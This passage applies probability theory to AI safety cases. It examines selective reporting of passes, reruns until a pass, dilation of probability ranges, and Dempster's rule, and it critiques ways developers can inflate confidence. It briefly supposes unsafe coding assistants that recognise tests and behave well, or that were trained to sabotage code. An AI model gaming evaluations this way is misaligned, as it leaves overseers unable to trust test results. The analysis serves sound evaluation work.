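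If the company starts from Beta(9, 1), its estimated pass rate is 0.90 and the variance is 9 / 1,100 ≈ 0.0082. One pass lowers the variance to 0.0069. One fail instead produces Beta(9, 2), which lowers the estimated pass rate to 0.82 and raises the variance to 18 / 1,452 ≈ 0.0124, about 50% more than before. The variance rises because the company had concentrated most of its probability near a perfect pass rate, and the fail spreads it over lower rates. The company would then need three passes in a row to bring the variance back to 0.0082, and its estimated pass rate would still be only 0.86.

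The variance does fall on average, to about 0.0074, since the company expects a pass nine times out of ten. But a developer using this model can't promise that every result will make its estimate more precise, even though every result adds a trial to its evidence.

### What can a developer say after a fail?

A company that has repaired its assistant can say, "We are in a better position than if we had released it untested," and cite the figures 0.80 and 0.85. It should also report the 0.918 it had before the test and explain why it thinks the repair worked. If its argument has moved from ability to safeguards, it can say, "We now rely on the safeguards," but it should report that the probability of an acceptable release has fallen from 0.970 to 0.913.

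If the company means that it has more evidence, it can say how many tasks it ran and whether the results supported the safety case. If it means that its estimate is more precise, it can say, "We now have a better estimate of how long the safeguards last," and give the estimate, even if it is 25 hours when the safety case needs 30. It can't shorten either statement to "the failed test made us more confident that the assistant is safe."

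## What if results are selected, or the evaluator misreads what was learned?

The analysis so far applies when the person updating on a result has seen everything the test produced. Reviewers of a safety case often haven't, because the developer decides which tests to run, how often to repeat them and which results to write up. This process, called the reporting rule, can leave reviewers with a file in which every result is favourable.

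### Publishing only the passes

In the made-up pass/fail test from earlier, a safe assistant passes with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.40. Suppose the company publishes only passes. Every result that reviewers read then raises their confidence, from 0.90 to about 0.955. But if they hear nothing, and they know that the company ran the test and would have published a pass, they can infer that the assistant failed, and their confidence should drop to about 0.43.

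Usually they won't know whether the company ran the test. Suppose they think there was an even chance that it did, whether or not the assistant is safe. They then expect silence with probability 0.525 if the assistant is safe and 0.80 if it is unsafe, so silence lowers their confidence to about 0.855. The drop is smaller because the company may not have run the test, but silence must lower their confidence somewhat if a published pass would raise it.

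Reviewers may never notice that a company has not reported a result, and so may not adjust their confidence as they should. If the company announced each test in advance, with a date for the results, reviewers would at least know when one was missing.

Reviewers should also discount favourable results if they know how the company chose them. Salow, in *The Externalist’s Guide to Fishing for Compliments* (2018), gives the example of a juror who has just heard the prosecution. The case sounds strong, but she knew in advance that the prosecution would mention only incriminating facts. If these are no more damning than she expected, she has no reason yet to think the defendant guilty. Similarly, ten good results in a safety report should raise a reviewer's confidence only if a developer who picks the best results would be more likely to produce a report that good with a safe model than with an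 unsafe one.

### Rerunning until a pass

A company can also get a pass by repeating the test. If it allows itself five independent tries, a safe assistant is almost certain to pass at least once, and an unsafe one will do so with probability 1 − 0.60⁵ ≈ 0.92. The likelihood ratio for passing at least once is therefore only about 1.08, compared with 2.375 for passing a single try.

| What the company reports | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards, starting from 0.90 |
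|---|---|---|
| Passed the only try | 2.375 | 0.955 |
| Passed at least once in five tries | 1.08 | 0.907 |
| Failed the first try, passed the second | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Failed all five tries | about 1/249,000 | below 0.0001 |

A company that passed on its second try could truthfully report that it "passed within five tries". A reviewer who knew only that would be 90.7% confident, although the full record supports only 64% confidence.

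These figures assume that the tries are independent. If the assistant behaves identically every time, rerunning the test leaves the ratio at 2.375. Real tests will often fall between these two cases.

A reviewer may not know how many tries there were. If she thinks it equally likely that the company allowed itself one try or five, the likelihood ratio for a reported pass is about 1.47, which raises her confidence to 0.93. A company that stopped after one try therefore has a reason to prove it.

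Repeating a test until it comes out well does no harm if the company reports every try. Salow discusses someone who tosses a coin, which is either fair or biased towards heads, until heads outnumber tails. She knows this will happen eventually, but the full record won't always be evidence of bias. A record of 50 heads and 49 tails favours a fair coin. If the biased coin would land heads 75% of the time, even three heads and two tails slightly favour the fair one.

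### When every message raises confidence

In the next constructed example, the evaluator receives only true messages, and each seems to support safety. A model either has flaw 1, has flaw 2, or is safe, and the evaluator considers the three equally likely. Each flaw has its own automated check. A check that finds nothing emails her a clearance. A check that finds its flaw should send an alarm, but the alarm is broken, so it sends nothing.

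| True state | Messages she receives | Probability of "safe" from the content alone | Probability of "safe" if she knows how messages arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw 1 | "Not flaw 2" | 1/2 | 0 |
| Safe | "Not flaw 1" and "not flaw 2" | 1 | 1 |
| Flaw 2 | "Not flaw 1" | 1/2 | 0 |

If she reads "not flaw 2" and crosses out flaw 2, two equally likely states remain, so her confidence that the model is safe rises from 1/3 to 1/2. "Not flaw 1" has the same effect, and if she receives both messages, her confidence rises to 1. Her confidence goes up whatever happens, and its average after the test is 2/3, twice what it was before.

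Her mistake is to ignore the missing email. If the model were safe, she would have received two clearances, so receiving only one means the model has the other flaw. (If an auditor instead always cleared exactly one flaw, choosing at random when the model was safe, a single clearance would leave her probability that the model is safe at 1/3.) An evaluator who knows how the messages arise ends up with a probability of 1 in the safe state and 0 in the other two, which averages to the prior of 1/3.

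Misreading the messages can leave her worse off than having no test. Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 1, releasing an unsafe one is worth −0.8, and withholding either is worth 0. Without the test, she would withhold the model, because releasing it has an expected value of −0.2. If she updates on the content of the messages, she is always at least 50% confident that the model is safe, so she always releases it and gets −0.2 on average. If she reads the messages correctly, she releases it only after two clearances and gets 0.33 on average.

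The conservation rule fails here because the things she thinks she learned overlap. They are "flaw 1 or safe", "safe" and "safe or flaw 2", and all three include the safe state. The rule needs results that form a *partition* of the possibilities, which means they can't overlap. In 1989, the economist John Geanakoplos studied information that doesn't form a partition. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, uses one of Geanakoplos's theorems to show that some information of this kind can still be worth having for every decision, even though people can expect it to raise their confidence in a claim. The release decision shows that the broken alarm isn't such a case.

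### Can anyone arrange to receive good news?

The evaluator could have noticed the missing email. Philosophers disagree about people who can't tell what they have failed to learn.

Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), argues that a correct theory of justification can't allow what he calls a *no-lose investigation*. Someone conducts one if she starts without justification for a claim, knows she won't end up with justification for its opposite, and knows she will end up with justification for the claim if it is true. He allows a few exceptions, such as cases where she will forget relevant evidence.

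Titelbaum's example is a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that his new jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, telling true stories if the rumour is true and inventing convincing ones if it is false. The jester's stories happen to be true. Some theories hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a source that is in fact reliable, which would make the king justified in now believing the rumour. Titelbaum thinks this absurd, because the king arranged to hear supporting evidence whether or not the rumour was true. A developer who told its test team to write a favourable report, truthfully if possible, would be in much the same position.

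Titelbaum considers several ways for a theory to avoid this result, such as accepting that people who lack justification for a claim always have justification to believe that they lack it. The king could then reason that a true rumour would have given him justification, so if he has none, the rumour is false. The investigation could therefore count against the rumour, unless he was certain to end up with justification for it. But if he knew beforehand that he would end up with it, he would already have had it before the jester spoke.

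Salow reaches a similar conclusion using probabilities. He calls an inquiry biased towards a claim if it can be expected, on average, to increase the evidence's support for that claim. Leaving aside tricks that depend on forgetting or irrationality, he argues that nobody can knowingly set up such an inquiry for themselves. Derek Parfit had suggested that someone who wants to believe in God could read books by believers and avoid books by atheists. Salow replies that such a reader already expects the believers to make some good points, and should have allowed for them. A book should move her towards belief only if it is better than she expected, and it may turn out to be worse.

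A problem arises if people can't always tell what evidence they have. On one popular view, someone who sees a red wall has conclusive evidence that it is red, while someone who sees a white wall under red light has no such evidence but can't tell that he lacks it.

Salow shows how a man who wants to believe he is popular could exploit this. He asks a friend who knows the truth to show him a red wall and play him real birdsong if he is popular. If he isn't, the friend flips a coin to decide whether to fake the wall with a red light or the birdsong with a bird flute, and leaves the other real. If he is popular, he gets conclusive evidence that both are real, and therefore that he is popular. If he isn't, he gets conclusive evidence that one is real, which rules out the possibility that he is unpopular and the friend faked that one. If the odds were even at the start, his evidence would support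 his popularity to degree 1 if he is popular and 2/3 if he isn't, so the support would rise either way. This has the same structure as the broken alarm.

Nobody would take this seriously as a way of finding out whether he was popular. Salow concludes that the view of evidence behind it is wrong, and that a person's evidence always settles what that evidence is, which he calls the *access principle*. If the principle holds, future evidence forms a partition and the averaging rule follows. Salow argues that if it can fail, someone could exploit the failure to bias an inquiry.

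Salow admits that this conclusion is radical. A sensible person can believe something false, and if only truths count as evidence, she may then be wrong about what her evidence includes. Under the access principle, this seems to be a failure of rationality. In a footnote, Salow says he suspects that a weaker view would be enough. On that view, the principle can fail, but rational people must always be sure that it holds for them, now and in the future.

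### Dorst's case for predictable shifts

Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, accepts that rational people can be unsure what their evidence supports, and he calls such evidence *ambiguous*. He thinks an update can be rational if the person expects her later opinions to guide every decision at least as well as her present ones. This standard is equivalent to the averaging rule when the evidence is unambiguous, but otherwise an update can satisfy one without satisfying the other.

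His main example is a word puzzle. Someone has seven seconds to decide whether a string such as P?A?ET (planet) can be completed to make an English word. There is a 1/2 chance that a word exists, and if one exists, she finds it half the time. If she finds it, her confidence that there is a word rises to 1. If she doesn't, the usual calculation gives 1/3. She finds a word a quarter of the time, so her average confidence afterwards is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, the same as before she tried.

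Dorst thinks this leaves out that a string may look like a word, and that she may rightly respond to that without being sure that it does. In his model, her confidence should be 2/3 if there is a word she misses and 1/3 if there is no word, but she can't tell for certain which figure is right. Her average confidence is then 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1 ≈ 0.58. She can expect her confidence to rise, even though the new figures are never less accurate than those from the usual calculation and are sometimes more accurate.

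Dorst tested whether people's opinions shift in this way. He recruited 250 people and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant did four tasks, each depending on a separate coin toss. In the word-puzzle condition, one group saw a solvable string when the coin landed heads, and the other saw one when it landed tails. Average confidence that the coin had landed heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second.

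The other participants saw marbles drawn from urns. A black marble proved how the coin had landed, while any other colour was weak evidence for the opposite result, but in both cases it was clear how to interpret the draw. Here the averages were 54.6% and 48.1%. The gap between the groups was therefore much larger for the word puzzles, which is what Dorst expected if ambiguity pushes opinions apart. (The 95% confidence interval for the extra gap was 7.2 to 22.6 percentage points, but he acknowledges that he had failed to plan this comparison when he registered the study.)

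The experiment gives less support to the claim that these shifts are rational. Dorst predicted that people who missed a word would be more confident than people looking at a string with no solution, because those who missed a word would pick up on hints. Among people who said they had found nothing, the averages were 42.0% and 39.0%, and the difference was not significant. It became significant when he classified only people who reported 100% confidence as having found a word, but he hadn't planned that analysis.

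Dorst also reports that the squared error of each group's average confidence fell from about 0.25 to 0.17. But an average can be accurate even if the individual answers are not, and the standard deviations he gives imply that the squared error of a typical answer was still about 0.249, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. He could reply that real people only approximate the rational response, but then the experiment mainly shows that opinions drift, not that they should.

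The forum post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* objects to the model itself. It argues that if the solver assigns a probability to each combination of "word" or "no word" with "found" or "not found" before looking at the puzzle, her evidence is no longer ambiguous and the predictable shift disappears. This is essentially the usual calculation, which Dorst rejects because it ignores the hints. One could add the hints as further possible results, but he would reply that she can't always tell which hint she received. The disagreement is over whether a rational person can respond correctly to something she can't identify with certainty. Salow's access principle implies that she can't if the hint is part of her evidence.

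### Would any of this excuse a safety case?

Titelbaum and Salow don't help a company that publishes only its passes. Dorst's argument requires people to be unsure what they have learned, but a company that knows its own reporting rule can list every message it might send, including silence, and knows which one it sent. If nothing else about the evidence is ambiguous, the averaging rule must hold by Dorst's own theorem.

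His theory also rules out a single update that is certain to raise confidence. If someone knows that a test will leave her at least 50% confident, she can trust that later opinion with all her decisions only if she is already at least 50% confident. The word puzzle meets this condition because her confidence falls to 1/3 when there is no word.

Dorst argues that a long series of puzzles can almost guarantee that someone will become confident that most of the coins landed heads. To get this result, he has to weaken his standard to cover only the questions she should care about, and allow her to forget each string after seeing it. A company preparing a safety case can keep the test records, so it has little excuse for forgetting them.

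His argument is more relevant to how a company checks its tests. He told MIT News that finding a flaw in a study gives clear evidence against it, while finding none can leave people unsure what to think. Suppose engineers look for scoring errors whenever the assistant fails a test but accept every pass. They will sometimes find a good reason to dismiss a fail, but never a pass. Each check may be reasonable, but their confidence in the assistant can be expected to rise. Dorst might excuse engineers who don't realise they work this way. Authors who know about the practice should either check the passes just as carefully or lower their confidence to allow for the errors they didn't look for.

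## What happens when confidence is a range of probabilities?

So far the company has given its safety claim a single probability, even where it had no good reason to prefer 0.90 to 0.85. It could give a range instead. A range might also seem to avoid the averaging rule, because its two ends can move differently.

Suppose three reviewers read the same safety case and give S, the claim that the coding assistant is safe, probabilities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Averaging these figures would hide the disagreement, so the company can keep a set of three *probability functions*, each containing one reviewer's probabilities for the assistant's safety and the test results. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, credit Joyce with comparing such a set to a committee whose members have different confidences. A single assessor can use a set too.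 Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, explain that someone who doesn't know what process generates the data can use a wider set to express greater uncertainty.

The *lower probability* of S is the smallest probability that any function in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. Here they are 0.80 and 0.95. The same set gives "the assistant is unsafe" a range of 0.05 to 0.20, so each range determines the other. Nothing in the set makes one value in a range more likely than another.

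The company can update the range with the *generalised Bayes rule*, which applies Bayes' rule to every function in the set and takes the smallest and largest of the new probabilities. Suppose the reviewers agree on the figures for the earlier pass/fail test, which give a likelihood ratio of 2.375 for a pass and 0.05 / 0.60 ≈ 0.083 for a fail.

| | Lower probability of S | Upper probability of S |
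|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| After a pass | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| After a fail | 0.25 | 0.61 |

For example, the lower value starts at odds of 4 to 1, and a pass raises them to 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.90. Both ends of the range rise after a pass and fall after a fail. A fail leaves the reviewers much further apart, although they agree completely about the test.

### Three ways a range could always rise

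With a range, "every result raises confidence" could mean any of three things:

- The lower value rises whatever the result.
- The upper value rises whatever the result.
- The whole new range lies above the whole old range, whatever the result. This is a *sure gain*.

Under the generalised Bayes rule, the lower end of the probability range can't rise after every result, and a sure gain is impossible. Both follow from a lemma that Gong and Meng prove by applying the averaging rule to one function at a time.

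Take the reviewer who gives S its lowest probability, 0.80. Her present probability is the average of her possible later ones, so after at least one result she will be at 0.80 or below. The new lower value can't be higher than her probability, so it can't have risen either. If P\* is her probability function, the argument is:

**old lower value = P\*(S) = sum of P\*(Rᵢ) × P\*(S given Rᵢ) ≥ smallest of the new lower values**

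The proof assumes that some function in the set reaches the lowest value, as one does here. The lemma also rules out a sure gain, because a sure gain would raise the lower value above the old upper value after every result. This protects the company from a guaranteed loss like the one in the earlier ticket trade.

The upper value can't fall after every result, by the same argument applied to the reviewer at 0.95. The rule therefore also excludes *contraction*, where the new range lies inside the old one whatever the result. But it allows the upper value to rise after every result.

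### When the upper value always rises

Suppose 90% of the assistants the company has built in a certain way turned out to be safe and 50% passed a certain test, but nobody recorded which ones passed. For its next assistant, the company therefore sets P(S) at 0.90 and P(pass) at 0.50, and includes every probability function that agrees with these two figures.

Out of 100 such assistants, 10 would be unsafe and 50 would pass. If all 10 unsafe assistants passed, 40 of the 50 that passed would be safe, so the probability of S after a pass would be 0.80. If none of them passed, it would be 1. The company doesn't know how many of the unsafe assistants would pass, so its range after a pass is 0.80 to 1. By the same reasoning, its range after a fail is also 0.80 to 1.

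This is called *dilation*. Whatever the result, the new range is wider than the old one and contains it. After either result, the company could truthfully announce that its highest estimate of safety had risen, but its lowest estimate would have fallen. If the safety case requires a lowest estimate of at least 0.85, it meets that requirement before the test and fails it afterwards, whatever the result.

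No single function in the set raises the probability of S after both results. The probabilities after a pass and after a fail must average 0.90, so P(S given fail) is 1.80 minus P(S given pass), and if one is 1 then the other is 0.80. The probability is 1 after a pass under a function on which every unsafe assistant fails, and 1 after a fail under a different function on which every unsafe assistant passes, perhaps because they recognise the test. Gong and Meng regard this as a kind of overfitting, since the rule takes its extreme values from different assumptions that can't all be true.

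Dilation can also come from missing data. In an invented election poll that Gong and Meng analyse, 40% of respondents give both their party and their preferred candidate, 20% give only the party, 20% only the candidate, and 20% neither. The answers in each group split evenly, so the share supporting Clinton could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Learning a respondent's party, whichever it is, widens the range of probabilities that she supports Clinton to about 17% to 83%.

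### Is dilation a defect?

In *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) investigated when dilation happens and what follows from it. In *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) pointed out that dilation conflicts with Ramsey and Good's result that free information is worth having before a decision.

The earlier release decision shows how. Releasing a safe assistant has a payoff of 1, releasing an unsafe one −5, and withholding it 0. Suppose the company is cautious and judges each option by the least favourable probability in its range. Before the test, releasing is worth 0.40, so the company would release. After either result, the least favourable probability that the assistant is safe is 0.80, so releasing is worth 0.80 × 1 − 0.20 × 5 = −0.20 and the company would withhold. It would therefore prefer not to see the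 result, and might even pay to avoid it.

Philosophers have argued about simpler cases. In one that Hibshman and Weninger describe, you toss a fair coin and then a coin whose bias you know nothing about. The probability that the two tosses match is exactly 1/2, because the first coin is fair. Once you see the first coin land, whether heads or tails, the tosses match only if the second coin lands the same way, so the probability of a match becomes the range 0 to 1. This looks odd, because seeing the first toss doesn't seem to give you any information about whether the second will match it.

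The philosopher Roger White uses a similar case to argue against ranges of probabilities. He says it seems absurd to abandon a probability of 1/2 after seeing something apparently uninformative, especially when you could tell beforehand that you would. Joyce defends dilation in such cases, arguing that the figure of 1/2 depended on not knowing how the fair coin had landed. Once you know, whether the coins match depends only on the other coin, and you have no basis for a precise opinion about how that one landed.

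Other defenders add that dilation occurs only when the evidence doesn't rule out a connection between the two events. Many of the most startling examples seem to involve unrelated events, but if you know that they are unrelated, your set of functions should reflect this. If the company replaced its test with a coin toss, every function in a sensible set would keep the probability of S at 0.90 after heads or tails, and the range wouldn't widen.

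This reply seems right for safety evaluations, where reviewers are often unsure about the connection. The 0.90 describes assistants built in this way as a group. Once the company knows that its assistant belongs to the half that passed, it needs a figure for that half, which it doesn't have. The wider range accurately reflects this gap, but the company still has an awkward incentive to avoid the test.

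Gong and Meng think dilation is more or less troubling depending on what the range means. If the range estimates some true probability, a procedure that is certain to widen it is plainly unhelpful. If its ends are prices at which someone would bet, a wider range only means that the person declines more bets, which isn't incoherent. A safety case that sets a minimum for the lower end of the range is closer to the betting interpretation, and a company that declines to release after either test result is being cautious. The company should still ask why it was willing to release without the test.

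More testing may not solve the problem. *Divisive conditioning* (1997) shows that in some models dilation persists even in the limit of unlimited data. Bayesians often point out that different starting opinions "wash out" as evidence accumulates, but Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, cite Seidenfeld and his co-authors' observation that people often care more about the short run. A company deciding whether to release a product next month certainly does.

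### Ignoring the result

One response to dilation is to ignore the result. Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, considers a person who knows that an event has a probability of 0.9 but has no idea how it relates to something she is about to observe. He also leaves the probability of the observation open, so her range after either result is 0 to 1. In the company's terms, her set would include a probability function on which every safe assistant fails and every unsafe one passes. Grünwald suggests that she may do better to ignore the observation and stay at 0.9. He says people often do this in practice and usually get away with it.

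He shows that this is "safe", meaning that if her loss depends only on the event and her action, her decisions will be exactly as good on average as she expects, whichever function in the set is correct. The company's release decision meets this condition. If the company commits to releasing the assistant whatever the test result, the release has an expected value of 0.40 under every function in the set.

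The guarantee fails if the stakes depend on the result, so a developer that takes a bigger risk because of a pass can't treat the result as irrelevant. Suppose a pass would let the developer sell the assistant to hospitals, where a safe assistant is worth 2 and an unsafe one −15. If the developer ignores the result and keeps its probability of safety at 0.90, it expects to gain 0.90 × 2 − 0.10 × 15 = 0.30 from the sale. But if every unsafe assistant passes, the correct probability after a pass is 0.80, and the expected value is 0.80 × 2 − 0.20 × 15 = −1.40.

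A company that uses Grünwald's approach in a safety case should commit to it before the test. Otherwise it could plan to count a pass as evidence, then ignore a fail as uninformative. This commitment also means the company can't cite the test in support of S. If a reviewer objects that a fail must be bad news, she is claiming to know something about how the test relates to safety. The company should then remove the functions that conflict with this knowledge, which may prevent dilation anyway.

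### Starting from complete ignorance

An auditor who knows nothing about the assistant might start with a range of 0 to 1. Gong and Meng prove that, under the generalised Bayes rule, no result can narrow this range if every function in the set gives that result at least some fixed positive probability. If one function gives S a probability of 0, the odds of S are 0, and multiplying them by a likelihood ratio leaves them at 0. A probability of 1 from another function also stays unchanged.

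Removing just the two extreme values makes no difference. Suppose the auditor allows every probability strictly between 0 and 1, and a pass has an impressive likelihood ratio of 1,000. A function that started at one in a billion is now at about one in a million, and others started even lower. The lower value is still 0. (Dempster's rule, which the next section explains, can narrow such a range, at a price.)

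Hibshman and Weninger call this *belief inertia*. Their example is an urn with 100 red, blue and yellow balls in unknown proportions. You draw a red ball and put it back, which should make you somewhat more confident that the next ball will be red. But each function in your set assumes a fixed mix of colours and treats the draws as independent. The range for the next draw therefore barely changes, because the draw only rules out functions that gave red a probability of 0. Similarly, if each function for the coding assistant fixes a sabotage rate and treats tasks as independent, 200 clean tasks barely affect the range for task 201.

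Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory of ranges, regards inertia as a natural consequence of starting with no information. Susanna Rinard argues that a completely imprecise set doesn't describe a possible state of mind, while Aron Vallinder thinks inertia is a widespread problem for some interpretations of these sets. Hibshman and Weninger propose adding probabilities about which functions in the set are correct, then probabilities about those, and so on. After one red ball, the probability of red would rise from 1/3 to about 0.51 in almost all the highest-level opinions, if a conjecture they have checked only in finite simulations is true. Their model learns by effectively giving every mix of colours equal weight, but an auditor may have wanted a range to avoid choosing how to weight the mixes.

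In practice, she can start with a less extreme range, such as 0.01 to 0.99. A single pass with a likelihood ratio of 2.375 then raises the lower value only to about 0.02, but eight independent passes raise it to 0.91. She needs a reason for choosing 0.01, though, because if she chose 0.0001, she would need 13 passes to reach 0.85.

### Can a range narrow whatever the result?

A range can become narrower after every result if it also moves. For example, if it starts at 0.40 to 0.60, and the likelihood ratio is 10 for a pass and 1/10 for a fail, the new range is about 0.87 to 0.94 after a pass and 0.06 to 0.13 after a fail. Both new ranges are about a third as wide as the original, but the pass is evidence for S and the fail is evidence against it.

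Contraction, where the new range always lies inside the old one, is much harder to achieve. Caprio and Seidenfeld, who call it constriction, prove that the generalised Bayes rule never produces it if the test has finitely many possible results. It is also impossible if the set of starting probabilities for S includes its end points. Both results assume, as is standard, that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities.

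Their exception needs both infinitely many results and a range that excludes its end points. Together, the functions in the set give S every probability strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. The possible results are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each is matched to a different fraction between 0.4 and 0.6. The likelihood ratios vary from function to function so that, after any result, every function gives S a probability equal to that result's fraction. The range therefore narrows to a single number inside the old range, whatever the result.

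Every function in this example obeys the averaging rule. Each one, such as the function that starts at 0.45, will rise after some results and fall after others, because none starts at the very bottom or top of the range. The possible later values also come as close as you like to 0.4 and 0.6, so the company could not have ruled out any part of the old range before the test.

Caprio and Seidenfeld find further exceptions if they drop the assumption about infinite lists. In one, every starting probability strictly between 0 and 1 becomes exactly 1/2 after every numbered result. But the probabilities of those results add up to at most 1/2, even though one of them must occur. These exceptions require infinitely many possible results, so they don't help a company whose test can end only in a pass, a fail or no report.

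Other procedures can narrow a range without any test, so a narrower range is not in itself a sign of better evidence. In a model due to Morris DeGroot, each member of a group repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of everyone's, and under mild conditions they reach a consensus. The three reviewers could use this procedure to replace their range of 0.80 to 0.95 with a single figure. Each would have learned what the others think, but would not have updated on new evidence about the assistant. Caprio and Seidenfeld also note that forgetting a result that caused dilation restores the narrower range. The company could therefore replace its range of 0.80 to 1 with its earlier figure of exactly 0.90 by deleting the test report.

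### What an assessor has to assume

An evaluation can help only if the assessor assumes something about how its results relate to safety. Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that when a set of probability functions includes all mixtures of its members, dilation can happen only if the result is irrelevant to the claim under at least one function in the set. Ruling out irrelevance therefore prevents dilation, and the stronger the relationship the assessor can defend, the more a pass can raise confidence.

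The table returns to the company with P(S) = 0.90 and P(pass) = 0.50, and shows its range under different assumptions.

| What the company assumes | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the test relates to safety | 0.80 to 1 | 0.80 to 1 |
| The test is irrelevant to safety | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A safe assistant is at least as likely to pass as an unsafe one | 0.90 to 1 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
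| A safe assistant is at least twice as likely to pass | 0.95 to 1 | 0.80 to 0.85 |

If the safety case needs a lower value of 0.85, the modest assumption in the third row is enough to make the test useful, because the case meets that requirement after a pass but not after a fail. But a pass raises the lower value only if the company can show that a safe assistant is more likely to pass than an unsafe one by some definite margin.

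If the lower value starts below the requirement, the company can calculate how large that margin must be. It is enough for every function in the set to give a pass a likelihood ratio of at least:

**required odds / odds at the lower starting value**

The three reviewers' lower value is 0.80, so a requirement of 0.85 means a ratio of at least 5.67 / 4, or about 1.42. If the lower value were 0.01, the ratio would have to be about 561, and if the lower value were 0, no ratio would be large enough.

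One sceptic can prevent the lower value from rising. Suppose the reviewer at 0.80 suspects that any unsafe assistant would recognise the test and behave well, and so be certain to pass. A safe assistant passes with probability 0.95, so her likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.95, and a pass lowers her probability to about 0.79. On her view, a fail would prove that the assistant was safe, because only safe assistants fail. Her opinions are coherent, and another pass on the same test will make her slightly more worried. To change her mind about the test, the company needs separate evidence, such as a trial showing that the test catches assistants that researchers have trained to sabotage code and to recognise tests.

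## Can belief functions make every result raise confidence?

With the generalised Bayes rule, the lowest probability of safety can't rise after every possible result. Several methods for putting numbers on safety cases use belief functions instead. Belief functions also give each claim a lower and an upper value, but engineers usually update them by a different rule, which can raise both values whatever the result.

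### Mass, belief and plausibility

The statistician Arthur Dempster developed the mathematics behind belief functions in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer turned it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. An assessor divides a total weight of 1, called *mass*, among sets of possibilities. She can give mass to a set without deciding how to split it among the set's members, which a single probability function doesn't allow.

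Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a company's coding assistant either is safe, has flaw 1 or has flaw 2. The assessor assigns:

- 0.5 to "safe"
- 0.2 to "flaw 1 or flaw 2", because some of her evidence points to a problem without showing which
- 0.3 to "safe, flaw 1 or flaw 2", because she doesn't know what to make of the rest

Her *belief* in a claim is the total mass on sets that guarantee it, and the claim's *plausibility* is the total mass on sets that allow it. Her belief in "safe" is therefore 0.5, and its plausibility is 0.8. Her belief in "unsafe" is 0.2. The two beliefs add up to only 0.7 because she hasn't committed the other 0.3 to either claim.

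Gong and Meng treat belief and plausibility as the lower and upper probabilities of a set of probability functions, but not every such set can be represented by a belief function. Gong and Meng cite Judea Pearl's observation that belief functions often can't express assumptions about conditional probabilities. This is awkward for evaluations, where an assessor usually wants to say how likely an assistant is to pass if it is safe.

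### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines two bodies of evidence as follows:

1. Pair each set from the first body of evidence with each set from the second, and multiply their masses.
2. Give the product to whatever possibilities the two sets have in common.
3. If they have none in common, discard the product. Then scale up the remaining masses so that they add up to 1.

Suppose one test supports "safe" with mass 0.6, another supports it with mass 0.5, and the rest of the mass in each is uncommitted. When the two are combined, the mass left uncommitted is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The rest goes to "safe", so the combined belief in safety is 0.8.

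An assessor can use the same rule to update on a report. She trims each set to the possibilities that fit the report, discards any set with nothing left, and rescales.

### An audit that always adds confidence

In the earlier example, the auditor always clears exactly one flaw. The model is safe, has flaw 1 or has flaw 2, each with probability 1/3. The auditor knows which and never lies. If the model has one flaw, she has to clear the other. If it is safe, she can clear either, and the evaluator knows nothing about how she chooses.

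This is a constructed version of the three prisoners puzzle, in which a guard names one prisoner who will not receive parole. Gong and Meng use the puzzle to compare updating rules. In the audit version, the evaluator's masses are:

- 1/3 on "safe, and the auditor clears either flaw"
- 1/3 on "flaw 1, and the auditor clears flaw 2"
- 1/3 on "flaw 2, and the auditor clears flaw 1"

If the auditor clears flaw 1, Dempster's rule has the evaluator narrow the first set to "safe, and the auditor clears flaw 1", discard the second and keep the third. Two equal masses remain, so her belief that the model is safe rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and its plausibility also rises to 1/2. The same steps give 1/2 if the auditor clears flaw 2, so either report raises her confidence.

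In 1977, Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed an alternative, the *geometric rule*, under which an assessor keeps only the sets that lie wholly within the report. The first set doesn't, because it also allows the auditor to clear flaw 2. The evaluator drops it, and her confidence in safety falls to 0 after either report.

To see what has gone wrong, let d be the probability that the auditor gives the report the evaluator received if the model is safe. The probability that the model is safe and the auditor clears flaw 1 is d/3. The probability that it has flaw 2 and she clears flaw 1 is 1/3. After this report, the probability of safety is therefore:

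**(d/3) / (d/3 + 1/3) = d / (1 + d)**

| Method | Probability of "safe" after either report | Value of d |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 1 |
| Geometric rule | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised Bayes rule | 0 to 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| Bayes' rule, if the auditor chooses evenly | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The evaluator gets 1/2 after hearing that flaw 1 is absent only if she assumes that the auditor would certainly clear flaw 1 if the model were safe. She gets 1/2 after the other report only if she assumes the same about flaw 2. These assumptions can't both be true, because the auditor clears only one flaw and the two probabilities must add up to 1. Under the geometric rule, she makes the opposite mistake and sets both probabilities to 0.

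Suppose the auditor of a safe model clears flaw 1 with probability d. Fixing d at any single value restores the averaging rule, because the two possible reports then contribute d/3 and (1 − d)/3 to the average, which add up to 1/3. For instance, if she always clears flaw 1 when she can, a report clearing flaw 1 raises the probability of safety to 1/2, but a report clearing flaw 2 proves that the model is unsafe.

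Confidence rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever flaw the auditor clears, so an evaluator who bets at these figures is sure to lose money on the earlier ticket trade.

The evaluator may not need to settle the value of d before deciding. After one flaw is cleared, the probability of the other is 1 / (1 + d), which is never below 1/2. If the company requires safety to be more probable than not, it should withhold the model under any of these rules. Gong and Meng similarly argue that the prisoner should swap places with the one the guard didn't name if he can.

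### The boxer and the wrestler

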